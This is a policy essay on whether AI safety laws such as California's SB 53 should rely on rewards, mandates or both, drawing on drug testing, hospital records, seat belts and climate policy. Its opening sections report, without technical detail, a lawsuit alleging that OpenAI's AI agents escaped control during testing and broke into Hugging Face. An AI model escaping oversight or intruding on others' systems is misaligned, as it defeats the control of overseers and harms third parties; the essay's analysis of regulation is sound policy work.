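The cover page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed their safeguards for testing, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions and broke its own internal policies.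 If those policies were part of OpenAI's published framework, breaking them would also violate SB 53. Such a violation could in principle support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices in general.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson told Boone that since the attack the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and engaged constructively with the attorney general. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

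The suit gives some support to David Sacks's view that existing law already holds AI companies responsible. Laws written without AI in mind let the state sue OpenAI over an incident that SB 53's reporting rules did not cover. But these laws don't fully replace a safety law, because a nuisance case starts after something has gone wrong, and a judge has to decide what precautions would have been adequate with little standard to go by.

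In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), Attorney General Bonta complains that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. In economic terms, the state is asking a court to make OpenAI bear the cost of an externality. The civil penalties might not do that. Each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, faces $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be only $400,000. If it counted every misled customer, the total could run to billions.

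The state's other demands could matter more. It wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and to make the company surrender any profits from the alleged violations. A binding order on how OpenAI tests its models would go further than SB 53, which lets each developer choose its own safeguards.

The investigation has also revealed that there were more than 80 incidents, a figure that had not been disclosed voluntarily. This supports legal compulsion, although the figure came to light through the attorney general's general powers of investigation rather than an AI safety law. Those powers have limits. Bonta says OpenAI answered the subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents.

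### The rest of the enforcement record

In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing new models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on the danger of losing control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Publishing summaries of catastrophic risk assessments by the time a model is released is one of the law's clearest duties for large developers. But only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so the Midas Project can do little more than publicize its complaint.

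In Europe, the AI Office sent its first requests for information only in August, so a fine by December would have been remarkably quick.

Changes in company practice are difficult to trace to these laws because the laws borrowed so much from what companies were already doing. In SB 53, the California Legislature acknowledged that major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry practice, but found that not all of them reported enough. CSIS likewise observes that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice, while stricter bills failed.

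Binding AI safety laws have most clearly affected companies' safety documents. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, and xAI's safety framework follows the risk categories in Europe's code. OpenAI made a more substantial change by setting new limits on internet access, but it did so after its models had escaped, and there is no evidence that a safety law prompted the change.

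The laws have had more visible effects on other governments. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, credits it with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. On 18 September 2026, Newsom also ordered California to speed up its recent AI oversight laws and consider more independent oversight and an emergency "kill switch", according to *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances 'Kill Switch'* (MyNewsLA, 2026). *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) points out that this revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. One incident in which nobody died was enough to bring back the kill switch, even though CSIS, whose analysis ends in June 2026, had concluded that it no longer had much support.

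### When would a fine change a decision?

The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, about half the combined figure for OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026, would take in that much about every ten minutes. The same developer's maximum fine under the EU's AI Act would be $1.5 billion, or 11 days of revenue.

Whether a fine is large enough depends on how much a company would save by breaking the rule. The next table shows how likely the maximum fine would have to be for a developer to comply if it cares only about money and gets no reward. It compares a report that costs $500,000 to prepare, the tests from the earlier race example, which have a net cost of $20 million, and a delayed release that loses the company $500 million. The third row shows a House proposal described below and assumes that a violation lasts a year.

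| Maximum fine | $500,000 report | $20 million tests | $500 million delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: $1 million | 50% | Never enough | Never enough |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation: $3 million | 17% | Never enough | Never enough |
| House draft: $1 million a day, or $365 million | 0.14% | 5.5% | Never enough |
| EU AI Act: $1.5 billion | 0.03% | 1.3% | 33% |

SB 53's penalty is reasonable for a law about paperwork but too small to enforce the duty to follow a framework when doing so is expensive. If a developer's framework required it to hold back a model and the delay would cost $500 million, the developer would save $499 million by releasing the model and paying the $1 million fine, even if it was certain to be caught.

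The table leaves out several things that make the state laws stronger. A company can commit more than one violation, and a lawsuit brings bad publicity, legal costs and the risk that embarrassing documents will become public. These consequences might worry a company raising money from investors more than the fine would. But regulators do not always impose the maximum fine, and they first have to find out about the breach.

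SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers or violations, so that breaches are more likely to be detected. Its new protections cover only staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, though other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law. If only a few insiders would know about a breach, these protections could deter it more than a larger fine that the company never expects to pay.

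### Objections to mandates

Critics of mandates argue that safety standards are too immature to write into law. The three laws largely avoid this problem by letting developers choose their own methods and requiring them to disclose what they do. Ziosi describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early could entrench ineffective rules but waiting could leave society exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence that later rules can use. But a company with an undemanding framework can easily comply.

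The Hugging Face case gives this objection some support, because lawmakers tried to define a reportable incident in 2025 and left out the kind that happened the next year. But their mistake was to require too little, and they didn't need a mature science of AI safety to know that a developer should tell the government when its models break into another company.

A more practical complaint is that the laws differ between states. A developer has 15 days to report an incident in California but will have 72 hours in New York. Illinois's SB 315 requires independent evaluation, while California and New York do not. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that such a patchwork is costly and confusing and that Congress should replace it with a single national law.

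The current differences between the rules look manageable for companies with billions in revenue. CSIS found that all nine sets of rules it compared share the same core requirements for safety frameworks, publication, risk assessment and risk reduction. A developer could write one framework to the strictest standard and meet the shortest deadline everywhere. This would become harder if states required incompatible safeguards or blocked different models. A national law would solve that problem whether it adopted the strictest state rules or the weakest.

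Smaller companies would struggle more with these costs, which is why SB 53 reserves most of its duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A start-up that builds an application on another company's model has no duties under the law. The EU's lower threshold covers more developers, so the objection is stronger there. However, the California Legislature warned that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. As computing gets cheaper, a revenue threshold could exempt a developer whose model is as dangerous as a large company's.

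Governments also lack expertise. California sends AI incident reports to its Office of Emergency Services, which is better known for dealing with wildfires and earthquakes, and Ziosi says the state needs stronger capacity for evaluating models. Hiring is difficult because AI companies want the same people. Since working on Ziosi's report, one writer has joined the Office of Emergency Services, but another has joined Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

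Governments can get some of this expertise from outside. Newsom has signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent safety assessments, according to the Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney's bill to assess potential AI safety risks*. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to evaluate models from five leading developers before release. The objection also does not favor rewards over mandates, because officials need the same expertise to judge whether a developer has earned a safety credit as to judge whether it has followed a safety rule.

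The last objection is that strict rules could help foreign rivals. This is a weak argument against SB 53, because writing reports takes a tiny part of a frontier developer's resources. Ziosi notes that AI made striking advances in the year after the law passed. Progress might have been faster without it, but there is no sign of serious damage. The objection is much stronger against a rule that could delay a model for months while a foreign competitor released an equivalent one. Lawmakers could reduce this disadvantage by setting deadlines for the government's decision and applying the rule to every model sold in the country, including foreign ones, but a foreign developer could still sell elsewhere in the meantime.

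### Bills before Congress

Several federal proposals would go well beyond disclosure, and the dispute over them is partly about whether they should replace state laws. The most detailed is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks much like California's. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per day.

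For three years, the draft would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Trahan's office says the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards. States could still regulate how people use AI. California's suit against OpenAI would probably survive, because the laws listed on its cover page apply to businesses in general.

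Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called overriding state laws a "generational mistake". His group supports rewards for safety research but also wants states to remain free to set requirements. He argues that the draft would turn today's minimum standards into a national maximum and stop states from responding to new dangers. This concern is serious because the field's first major incident exposed a gap in a law less than a year after the law took effect. The three-year limit reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because AI can change a lot in that time.

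The Senate bill that negotiators were drafting in September would also override state AI laws, but it would be stricter on developers. It would let the federal government block unsafe models and would impose a duty of care, a general legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. All three serious proposals before Congress by early December, including the SAFE AI Act, contain a similar blocking power.

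But blocking releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the models escaped during testing. To prevent that, Congress would also have to regulate how developers test and use models internally. The House draft partly does this by requiring frameworks to cover the risk that a model used internally will get around human oversight. However, it uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, which has thresholds of 50 deaths or injuries and $1 billion in damage. If Congress also limited incident reports to events on that scale, a developer might not have to report another break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

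## What happened when other fields tried both rewards and requirements?

No government has used rewards and requirements together on frontier AI for long enough to compare them, so the evidence has to come from older policy problems. Drug testing is probably the closest match, because Congress has both rewarded companies for testing their products on a neglected group of users and required them to do so.

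### Testing medicines on children

Doctors often give children medicines that companies have tested only on adults. Under the Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act of 2002, the FDA can ask a company to study a drug in children. The company can decline without penalty, but if it does the study, it gets six more months of sales without generic competition.

The Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003 requires companies that apply to sell a new drug to study it in children, although the FDA can postpone or waive the studies. The FDA had issued a rule with a similar requirement in 1998. A federal court struck the rule down in 2002 because the agency lacked the authority, which Congress then granted, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA’s Authority to Ensure That Drugs Prescribed to Children Are Safe*.

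Companies usually accepted the reward, agreeing to 173 of the FDA's 214 requests for studies of drugs still on patent, according to *Pediatric Drug Research* (2007), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. About 87 percent of the drugs that earned the extra months had important changes to their labels, American Medical News (2007) reported, although the process could take almost three years. But nobody studied the drugs in the other 41 requests. The FDA could refer those requests to a foundation linked to the National Institutes of Health, but the foundation had not funded any of the studies.

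The reward was probably too small for some of those drugs and far too large for others, because the value of six extra months depends on a drug's sales. Suppose the extension earns a company a quarter of the drug's annual sales in profit, and the studies cost $20 million. A drug with sales of $2 billion a year earns its maker $500 million, or 25 times the cost. A drug with sales of $40 million earns only $10 million, so its maker declines. Congress could persuade the maker of the smaller drug to do the studies by doubling the extension to a year, but the maker of the bestseller would collect another $500 million for studies it was already willing to do.

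*Pharmaceutical research in paediatric populations and the new EU Paediatric Legislation* cites a 2007 finding by Li and colleagues that the extension overpaid the makers of blockbuster drugs, while some other companies stood to lose money on the studies.

The Treasury doesn't pay for this reward directly, but patients, insurers and public health programs pay high prices for longer. *What is the impact of intellectual property rules on access to medicines?* describes an estimate that an extension of the same length on three classes of drugs cost Utah's Medicaid program $2.2 million over 18 months, which projects to $430 million nationwide.

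The requirement has produced more studies and more label changes than the reward, according to figures in *Drug Development for Pediatric Populations* and *Extemporaneous Formulations for Pediatric Patients*:

| | Reward only | Requirement only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 273 studies completed, September 2007 to June 2010 | 51 | 151 | 71 |
| 768 products with label changes, 2002–2019 | 21% | 63% | 16% |

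These counts make the requirement look somewhat more effective than it was, compared with the reward. The requirement applies automatically to new drugs, whereas the FDA has to request studies before a company can earn the reward. The Institute of Medicine's *Safe and Effective Medicines for Children* (2012) adds that some of the label changes credited to the requirement concern products that companies had studied in children from the outset, so requirements, like rewards, can be credited with studies that companies would have done anyway. Even after a generous allowance for both problems, the requirement led to many studies that no reward had paid for.

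When Congress renewed both laws in 2007, it considered why the government should pay for studies it can require. One good reason at the time was that the requirement covered only the use for which a company sought approval. A drug for an adult cancer that rarely occurs in children usually needed no children's studies, even if it might treat a cancer that children do get. The reward could pay for that research. Of the 254 drugs that earned the extension from 2002 through 2023, 42 were cancer treatments, according to *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs*. Congress closed this gap for new cancer drugs with the RACE for Children Act of 2017. For applications since August 2020, a company must study a new cancer drug in children if the drug acts on a molecular target relevant to a childhood cancer. Outside cancer, the reward can still pay for studies of uses that the requirement does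 not cover.

Neither law does much for older medicines whose patents have expired. This is a large part of why only a third of the drugs on the World Health Organization's list of essential medicines for children come in forms that suit a child's age.

An AI law could divide the work in the same way, by requiring tests for known dangers and paying for research beyond them. Such a law would be harder to enforce, because the FDA already decided whether a drug could go on sale, and no American agency has that power over AI models. AI tests are also less conclusive. A trial can establish a safe dose for a child, but if testers fail to get instructions for a weapon out of a model, someone else may still succeed. The 41 refusals mainly endangered children who took those drugs, while a single untested AI model could harm people who never used it.

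### Paying hospitals to go digital

The HITECH Act of 2009 offered payments to hospitals and doctors that adopted electronic health records, and from fiscal year 2015 it cut Medicare payments to those that had not. The American Hospital Association (2017) puts the incentive program at $27 billion. Relias Media's *HITECH Incentives Made a Difference in Hospital EHR Adoption* puts the payments to acute care hospitals at about $21 billion.

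Critics said that hospitals might have bought the systems anyway. To find out, Julia Adler-Milstein of the University of Michigan and a Harvard colleague used eight years of survey data to compare hospitals that could claim the payments with hospitals that could not. Only short-term acute care hospitals were eligible. The University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017) gives the annual rise in the share of hospitals with electronic records, here in percentage points:

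| | Before the payments | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible hospitals | 3.2 | 14.2 | +11.0 |
| Ineligible hospitals | 0.1 | 3.3 | +3.2 |

Adoption at ineligible hospitals, which were not paid, sped up by 3.2 points a year. If adoption at eligible hospitals would have sped up by the same amount without the act, it would have risen by 6.4 points a year, and the act accounts for the remaining 7.8. On that assumption, about 55 of every 100 eligible hospitals that adopted records in those years did so because of the act.

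That is an impressive result for a reward. In the earlier example of a 20 percent research credit and a responsiveness of 0.5, only $10 million of the $110 million in subsidized research was new. However, the hospital estimate depends on the comparison group. Ineligible hospitals treat different patients and may have had less use for the software, so they might have adopted it more slowly even with the same offer.

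Nobody can divide the 7.8 points between the payments and the later cuts, because the ineligible hospitals were subject to neither. Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption* reports that Adler-Milstein attributes the gain to HITECH as a whole. Most of the growth came before Medicare had cut any hospital's payments, which suggests that the money mattered a great deal. But the cuts were in the 2009 act, so a hospital choosing software in 2012 knew that it would be paid for buying then and penalized for waiting too long. HITECH is therefore strong evidence for combining a reward with a scheduled penalty, but much weaker evidence for a reward alone.

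The National Academy of Medicine's *HITECH Act Drove Large Gains in Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* suggests that the act could be a model for spreading other valuable technologies. For AI, it is the best model for equipment that labs can install and inspectors can see, such as stronger protection for model weights or software that monitors AI agents. It is a poor model for restraint, because a lab that holds back can lose ground to its rivals, while a hospital that spends a year installing software doesn't lose patients to one that skipped the work, and it gets a useful system at the end.

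The federal government also had unusual power over hospitals. Few of them could survive without Medicare's money, so the Medicare cut was close to a mandate. It buys a much smaller share of what AI companies sell, so a threat to withdraw its business would have less force. Partial adoption also helped more with electronic records, because each additional hospital that had them was progress, whereas thieves need only one lab with poor security.

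### Seat belts before and after the law

Arbel uses two carmakers to introduce the case for rewards. In 1956 Ford advertised seat belts and other safety features, but the campaign "failed to give Ford a competitive edge". Three years later Volvo made the three-point belt standard, let its competitors copy the design for free, and went on to build a famous brand. Arbel wants American AI to have its own "Volvo moment".

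No government paid either company to do this, so the examples cannot show how well public rewards work. But they help show how far customers' demand for safety can spread a good idea, and a buyers' credit or a safety medal would try to strengthen that demand.

Ford's campaign was more successful than its reputation suggests. Ronan (1979), in *Seat Belts*, a study for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes how Ford spent a third of its $21.8 million advertising budget on safety and then ran short of belts. Its suppliers were used to making about 50 buckles a month, and Ford suddenly wanted 1,000 a day. Ford's market share rose from 27.6 to 28.4 percent in a year when the industry's sales fell by more than a quarter.

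Ford still dropped the safety theme within months. Its executives cited poor sales, but some critics blamed General Motors, which believed that talk of crashes hurt the whole industry and reportedly pressed Ford to stop. An AI company could face similar pressure from rivals if it advertised its safety by emphasizing AI's dangers.

Although seat belts were a popular option, customers ordered them on only 11.2 percent of 1956 Fords, and probably on 5 to 7 percent of new cars across the industry. A pair for the front seat cost about $30 and could save the buyer's own life. Customers have much less reason to pay for protection against an AI disaster that would mostly hurt other people.

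Seat belts spread faster in the early 1960s. More than 15 percent of the 6.9 million cars built in 1962 had them, according to Automotive Fleet. In 1963, Time reported that 8 million of the 65.5 million cars on American roads, about 12 percent, had belts, and that the industry expected them to be standard on all new cars by 1965.

By then, however, states had begun to require seat belts. Wisconsin was the first to order them in new cars, starting with 1962 models, because most drivers were "reluctant to spend the few extra dollars" on them, as Time put it. By 1963, six states and the District of Columbia had passed such laws and 30 more states had bills pending, so carmakers could expect the requirement to spread. The federal government required belts in all new passenger cars from 1 January 1968, in a standard based on the laws of 32 states, according to a letter from NHTSA's chief counsel,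 Dubbin (1996).

The rule put belts into cars but did not get people to wear them. The next table combines figures from NHTSA (1983), the federal health bulletin MMWR, *Restraint System Use in 19 U.S. Cities* (Datta and Guzek, 1991) and NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026). The 1979, 1982 and 1990 figures cover drivers in 19 cities, and the others cover the whole country.

| Date | Share wearing belts | States that required adults to wear them |
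|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 10.9% | None |
| 1982 | 11.3% | None |
| Early 1985 | 15% | New York, then others during the year |
| End of 1985 | 23% | Nine states and the District of Columbia |
| 1990 | 49.0% | Most states |
| 2025 | 91.3% | All except New Hampshire |

More than twenty years after Volvo gave away its seat belt design, about one American driver in nine wore a belt of any kind. According to AAA Northeast, Volvo estimated in 2002 that its invention had saved more than a million lives. That may well be right, but belts save only people who wear them, and most Americans didn't wear one until after states began to require it.

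Seat belt laws were not the only reason belt use rose. In 1990, 61.8 percent of women and 48.0 percent of men wore belts when driving in areas with a law, compared with 42.8 and 30.0 percent in areas without one. That difference is large, but belt use in areas without a law was also far above its 1982 level. Some cars had automatic belts by then, and attitudes had probably changed as more people buckled up.

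Enforcement also made a difference. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) reports that 80 percent of people wore seat belts in states where police could stop a driver just for not wearing one, compared with 69 percent in states where police needed another reason or had no belt law to enforce. Belt use was also about 6 percentage points higher where fines and court costs came to at least $30. By 2025, the gap between states that allowed stops for belt use alone and the other states had narrowed to about 3 points.

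A federal threat did much to bring about state seat belt laws. In 1984, the Transportation Department ordered carmakers to phase in airbags or automatic belts, but said it might drop the requirement if states with two thirds of the population made people wear seat belts by April 1989. The industry set up an organization to lobby for state laws. The states missed the target, so the requirement stayed, along with the state laws that had passed. Companies can therefore push hard for a mandate on their customers if it might spare the companies a stricter one. AI developers have a similar reason to favor rules on how people use their models.

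Seat belts also provide the best example of a mandate that went wrong. NHTSA required 1974 models to have an interlock, which kept the car from starting until the people in front fastened their belts. The agency had paid for only one study of such devices. At first the interlock increased belt use. In the new cars, 59 percent of drivers wore belts, compared with 28 percent in 1973 models that had only a light and a buzzer. But drivers hated the interlock, many disconnected it, and Congress soon banned NHTSA from requiring it.

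The agency fell back on a reminder lasting four to eight seconds. In a test with rental cars, 13.1 percent of drivers with an eight-second reminder wore belts, compared with 12.8 percent of those with no reminder. This ineffective standard was still in force in 2004. The episode gives some support to Arbel's warning about writing rules too early, since a hasty mandate provoked a backlash that restricted the regulator for decades. A rule on how labs test their models would annoy far fewer voters, but one that made popular chatbots refuse ordinary requests could provoke a similar backlash.

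Congress considered a 1982 bill from Senator John Danforth that would have given manufacturers a refundable tax credit for airbags and put an excise tax on new cars without them (Senate Finance Committee, *Tax Credits for Installation of Airbags*, 1982). This combination was close to the feebate discussed earlier. The bill never became law, so nobody knows whether it would have spread airbags sooner than the mandate did.

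A law on car safety equipment binds a few manufacturers whose products an inspector can check, much as a rule on AI safety frameworks binds a few labs. Whether a lab follows its framework day to day is more like whether a driver wears a seat belt, but it is harder to check because police can't see a lab's work from outside as they can see a driver's belt.

### Can rewards prepare the way for requirements?

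Arbel hopes that rewards for AI safety will make it easier to introduce stricter rules later. Climate researchers call this approach policy sequencing, and CITRIS's *How to beat the climate crisis?* sums it up as "carrots buy sticks". In *Winning coalitions for climate policy* (2015), Jonas Meckling and colleagues argue that subsidies help clean-energy companies grow, and that these companies then lobby for a price on carbon, which would hurt their polluting competitors.

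Climate policy offers suggestive evidence. Of 54 countries, states and other bodies that had adopted a carbon price before 2013, nearly two thirds had first introduced a feed-in tariff or a renewable portfolio standard, according to Grist. A feed-in tariff lets households and companies sell the renewable power they produce, and a renewable portfolio standard requires a certain share of electricity to come from renewable sources.

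A portfolio standard is a requirement, so these figures do not show that rewards came first. Meckling and colleagues argued for what they call green industrial policy, which includes standards as well as subsidies and tax rebates, according to the Wisconsin Energy Institute's *The best climate change policy path might be industrial green growth*. They advised building up clean industries before pricing carbon, but never claimed that a government could do this with rewards alone.

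The figure also leaves out places that promoted renewable energy but never went on to price carbon. Suppose 35 places did both and 35 stopped at the first step. Only half of the places that promoted renewables would then have gone on to price carbon. If 350 had stopped there, only one in eleven would have. The figure would be nearly two thirds in both cases, because it counts only places that adopted a carbon price.

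The theory has since faced a harder test in the United States. In 2022 Congress chose subsidies over a carbon price. The Inflation Reduction Act offered large tax credits for wind and solar power, electric cars and other clean technology. According to the theory, the companies that benefited should have become a strong enough lobby to keep the credits and eventually win stricter rules. Instead, Congress cut back most of the support in 2025, in the same tax and spending bill from which the Senate had removed the moratorium on state AI laws. The bill soon ended the credits for electric car buyers and set early deadlines for new wind and solar projects. Congress had still not adopted a national carbon price by then.

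This is a real setback for the theory but doesn't refute it. Three years is a short time to build an industry, and the completed projects will keep producing power. Requirements can disappear just as quickly, as the interlock did in the 1970s and Biden's AI order did in January 2025. But a large subsidy costs more as more people claim it, which makes it more tempting for Congress to cut when it needs money for something else.

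Starting with incentives and adding requirements later could be harder in AI than in clean energy. Clean-energy subsidies created companies that would gain from a carbon price at the expense of coal and oil, but a safety research credit would go mainly to frontier developers, which a later mandate would bind. A government that wanted to build support for stricter rules would do better to pay independent testing companies, auditors and security firms, because their business would grow if the law required their services.

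Subsidized research could also help without any lobbying, because a law requiring a safety technique will meet less resistance once the technique is cheap and reliable.

HITECH suggests a safer way to move from rewards to requirements. Congress wrote the payments and the later cuts into one act, so the cuts didn't need a new vote. An AI law could likewise offer credits for adopting certain safety tests for three years and make those tests compulsory in the fourth. A future Congress could still repeal the requirement, but otherwise it would take effect on schedule. Under an incentives-only policy, adding a requirement later would take a new vote.

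### A measure that everyone accepts

In all of these fields, officials could pay for or require something that an outsider can check. The FDA can read a study, and a meter can record how much power a wind farm produces. To measure belt use, NHTSA sends observers to the roadside to look for shoulder belts. Researchers also know that wearing a belt reduces a front-seat passenger's risk of dying in a crash by 45 percent.

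We can count many things in AI safety, such as the tests a lab has run or the auditors it has hired, but nobody has a figure like 45 percent for how much any of them reduces the chance of a catastrophe. This is the main reason for caution about applying these four cases to AI. It weakens the lesson about rewards at least as much as the lesson about requirements.

Seat belts once lacked an agreed measure too. When Consumers Union tested 39 brands in early 1956, two thirds failed to meet minimum standards, and the carmakers' association had just helped to block an attempt to write a common standard. Many people also believed that being thrown clear of the car in a crash was safer than staying inside.

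Better records of accidents changed that. Ronan describes how Elmer Paul, an Indiana police sergeant, began collecting detailed reports on how people died in crashes they might have survived. Researchers at Cornell University extended the work to injuries of every kind and found that being thrown from the car more than doubled the risk of serious injury. California's SB 53 still resembles Paul's early work, because most of its categories of reportable incident cover only cases where someone was hurt. For AI to get a measure as good as the one for seat belts, regulators will probably need reports of near misses too.

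| Case | What the reward was for | What the law required | Who stayed out | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's medicines | Studies the FDA requested, for six extra months without generic competition | Studies in children for new drugs, with exceptions | Companies declined 41 of 214 requests, and older drugs mostly escaped both laws | 63% of label changes came under the requirement alone and 21% under the reward alone |
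| Hospital records | Adopting electronic records | No outright duty, but Medicare later paid less to hospitals without them | Ineligible hospitals, which faced neither the payments nor the cuts | Adoption rose by an extra 7.8 points a year under the two together |
| Seat belts | No government reward, only customers' demand | Belts in new cars from 1968, and wearing them under state laws from the mid-1980s | About 89% of Ford's customers in 1956, and a similar share of drivers in 1982 | Belt use rose from 11% in 1982 to 49% in 1990 and 91% in 2025 |
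| Clean energy | Wind and solar power, electric cars and other clean technology, from 2022 | No national carbon price | Anyone who preferred to go on polluting | Congress cut back most of the subsidies in 2025, before any carbon price followed |

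## Do rewards work only with a credible penalty behind them?

A reward that covers the full cost of a precaution needs no penalty behind it. But the rewards governments can afford usually cover only part of the cost, and the company has to pay the rest. It may be willing to if it faces a background threat, which is the prospect of a stricter law if voluntary action falls short. *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018) reviews a literature in which several scholars argue that voluntary programs work best with a strong threat behind them.

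### How a threat lowers the price

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, supplied the standard model. In a simplified version, a regulator offers a company a deal in which it takes precautions voluntarily and receives a reward R. If the company refuses, there is a chance q that the legislature imposes a mandate that costs the company M. Refusing therefore costs it qM on average, so it will accept precautions that cost up to

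R + qM

This is the compliance condition from the discussion of races, with the mandate itself as the penalty. Suppose the mandate would cost the company $10 million:

| Chance of a mandate | Most the company will spend with no reward | Reward needed for $10 million of precautions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | $10 million |
| 30% | $3 million | $7 million |
| 60% | $6 million | $4 million |
| 90% | $9 million | $1 million |

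A government that promises never to regulate has to pay the full $10 million. When the White House asked Congress in March 2026 not to create an AI regulator and to stop the states from acting, it also raised the amount that a later government would have to offer as a safety reward.

The regulator also has a reason to accept a deal. Suppose a mandate would cost a company $10 million, but the company could provide the same protection for $8 million by choosing its own methods, and half the protection for half the money. If the chance of a mandate is 30 percent, a regulator that refuses a deal can expect 30 percent of the mandate's protection on average. The company could provide that much for $2.4 million and would be willing to spend up to $3 million, its expected cost without a deal, which would buy 37.5 percent. Both sides gain from any deal between those two amounts, but the public gets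 at most 37.5 percent of the protection a mandate would provide. If the chance of a mandate were 80 percent or more, the company would be willing to provide all of it.

This matches the results in Segerson and Miceli (1997), *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, the working paper on the same subject. With a single company, a deal that benefits both sides always exists, but how much the company does depends on how likely legislation is. If legislation is likely enough, the deal can achieve the best level of protection, but it may not.

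The threat of a mandate is less effective on several companies than on one, because each would like the others to pay to prevent it. Suppose Congress will certainly impose a mandate costing each of six developers $10 million unless they spend a total of $24 million on safety. Three developers could do this for $8 million each. If one of the three dropped out, the other two would have to spend $12 million each, which is more than the mandate would cost them, so they would stop too and the mandate would follow. Each of the three therefore has a reason to keep paying, while the other three avoid the mandate without spending anything.

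Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found that when a whole industry faces a tax unless it meets a common target, some companies free ride, but a subset of the industry still finds it worthwhile to take part. That may be good enough for air pollution, but the AI developers that do nothing may include the most dangerous one. Threatening each developer separately would avoid this problem.

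### When a promise wards off the law

In the model, a company signs in order to make the threat go away. The worry is that it can do this too cheaply.

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) assume that campaigning for a new law takes the public time and money. Companies can prevent a campaign by restraining themselves just enough that it isn't worthwhile. Suppose a safety law would be worth $10 million to the public and a campaign sure to win it would cost $4 million. If companies voluntarily provide $6 million of the benefit, the law would add only $4 million, so nobody has a reason to campaign. If the campaign would cost $9 million, companies need to provide only $1 million.

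In this example the public is no worse off than if it had campaigned, because it saves the cost of campaigning. But that depends on people knowing what the companies are doing. A company whose program looks twice as protective as it is could prevent the $4 million campaign with $3 million of real protection. The secrecy around AI safety work makes this a serious possibility, which is another reason to require disclosure even under a policy that otherwise relies on rewards.

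Maxwell and colleagues also studied releases of toxic chemicals in the United States, using membership in conservation groups as a measure of how likely new regulation was. Companies cut their releases more when membership rose. This is evidence that threats work, and also that they weaken when the public is poorly organized. Companies can also try to weaken the threats themselves. Glachant (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, models the chance of a law as an outcome of the political process, so a company can spend money on lowering that chance instead of on precautions.

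A threat also has to stay credible after companies sign. If the chance of a mandate falls from 30 to 10 percent once press attention fades, a company that promised $3 million of precautions has a financial reason to carry out only $1 million of them. Xepapadeas (2004) concludes that a successful program may need mandatory features alongside the voluntary ones, so that companies comply as well as sign. Most of the promises companies made at the White House and in Seoul had no such features.

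### Carrots and sticks in the laboratory

*The Carrot or the Stick* (Andreoni, Harbaugh and Vesterlund, 2002; published 2003) tested rewards, penalties and the two together in an experiment. In each round, one player proposed how to split $2.40 with another. In the basic version, the second player could only accept the split. In the other three versions, the second player could give up some money to raise the proposer's earnings, to lower them, or to do either, depending on the version. No two people played together more than once.

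Rewards alone did little to make proposers more generous. Penalties alone did somewhat more, and the two combined had a much larger effect. The second players' willingness to pay for rewards also depended on whether they could punish, which suggests that rewards and penalties work differently together than apart.

The experiment supports combining rewards and penalties, but its rewards were less certain than a government's tax credit. A proposer had to guess whether a stranger with nothing to gain would reward a fair offer, whereas a developer that qualifies for a credit can be confident of getting it. Rewards may therefore have been weak in the experiment partly because proposers doubted they would receive them.

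When people play together repeatedly, rewards do better. *Carrots trump sticks for fostering cooperation* (Yong, 2009) describes an experiment by David Rand of Harvard and colleagues, in which teams could contribute to a common pot or hold back and benefit from what others put in. After many rounds, players who could reward or punish one another cooperated more than those who could do neither. Groups that used rewards ended up with far more money than groups that used punishments. AI companies and regulators also deal with each other repeatedly, so this result favors rewards. But neither experiment included anything like a catastrophe, since players lose only a little money when someone defects and can try again in the next round.

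### Responsible Care and the Clean Air Act

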